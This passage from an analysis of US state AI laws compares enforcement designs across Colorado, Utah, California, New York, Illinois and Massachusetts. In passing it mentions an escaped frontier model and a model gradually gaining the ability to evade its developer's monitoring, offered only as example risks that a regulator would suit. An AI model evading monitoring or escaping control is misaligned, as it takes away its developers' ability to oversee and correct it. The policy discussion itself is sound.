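Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with narrower rules on automated decisions. The new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Under both versions, the attorney general is the sole enforcer and also writes the regulations.

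The 2024 version would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The replacement relies more on notifying the people affected, who can ask for a human to review an unfavourable decision. A rejected job applicant who is notified has a reason to complain, but nobody could similarly notify everyone whom an escaped frontier model might harm.

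#### Utah: one office to punish, another to learn

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the act and can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation without first going to court. The attorney general represents the division in court cases.

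A separate Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studies the technology and advises legislators. It can also agree to relax certain rules or reduce fines for a company while the company tests a product. This gives businesses some reason to talk to the office about problems before they become public. But both bodies are in the state's Department of Commerce, so a cautious company would still want the agreement to specify what the office may share with the other.

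#### California's chatbot law: a health office and private lawsuits

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Operators must describe their safety procedures and state how many times they referred users to a crisis service, without identifying any user. The office will publish data from the reports.

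The office cannot fine a company, but anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for an injunction and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. SB 243 does not name a state enforcer, although the attorney general could try to use the Unfair Competition Law.

### Three designs and the harms they suit

Apart from SB 243, these laws and bills fit roughly into three designs.

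Texas and Colorado rely on the **attorney general alone**, as would Massachusetts. This design seems to suit harms to identifiable people, who can complain and whom a court can compensate. An attorney general does not need an early-warning system if customers will complain on their own. The design works less well if victims cannot see what happened to them, which is why Colorado's notices matter.

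For frontier AI, California and Illinois chose to have one office receive reports and the attorney general enforce the law. This arrangement suits sudden dangers that may spread, provided that reports arrive quickly. The company may be the only one that knows about such a danger, so the state can't wait for complaints.

New York is the clearest example of a state that divides the work between a specialist regulator and the attorney general. A specialist regulator suits risks that build up over months, such as a model's growing ability to evade its developer's monitoring. Like a regulator, Utah's consumer protection division can impose fines itself, but its staff deal with every kind of business, and the AI specialists work in another office.

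The Massachusetts bill fits this pattern least well. It concerns the same catastrophic risks as the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it would give nearly all the work to the attorney general. If the type of harm determined the type of office, we would expect the bill to use an emergency office, as California does, or a regulator.

This may be partly because the Massachusetts attorney general already writes consumer protection regulations, so rulemaking under the bill would be less of a change than for an office that only litigates. The bill would also have outside evaluators do the technical checking and leave urgent warnings to the police and other public safety agencies. Someone would still do each job that catastrophic risk requires, but most of these people would not be state employees.

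That weakens the pattern but doesn't overturn it. A state needs to be able to respond to an emergency, judge a technical claim and bring a case, but it doesn't need a separate office for each. Massachusetts would be taking a risk by relying on the evaluators, however. If there are too few good ones, or they depend too much on repeat business from developers, its attorney general would have no technical agency to turn to.

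SB 243 raises a different difficulty for the pattern. A chatbot's victims are individuals, which would suggest an attorney general, but the legislature sent the reports to a health office. The contents of the reports explain this choice better than the type of harm does. Staff who work on suicide prevention can interpret figures on crisis referrals without the power to sue. But if those figures suggested that one company's chatbot was dangerous, the office could do little under SB 243 except publish them, and a user or a bereaved parent might have to bring the case.
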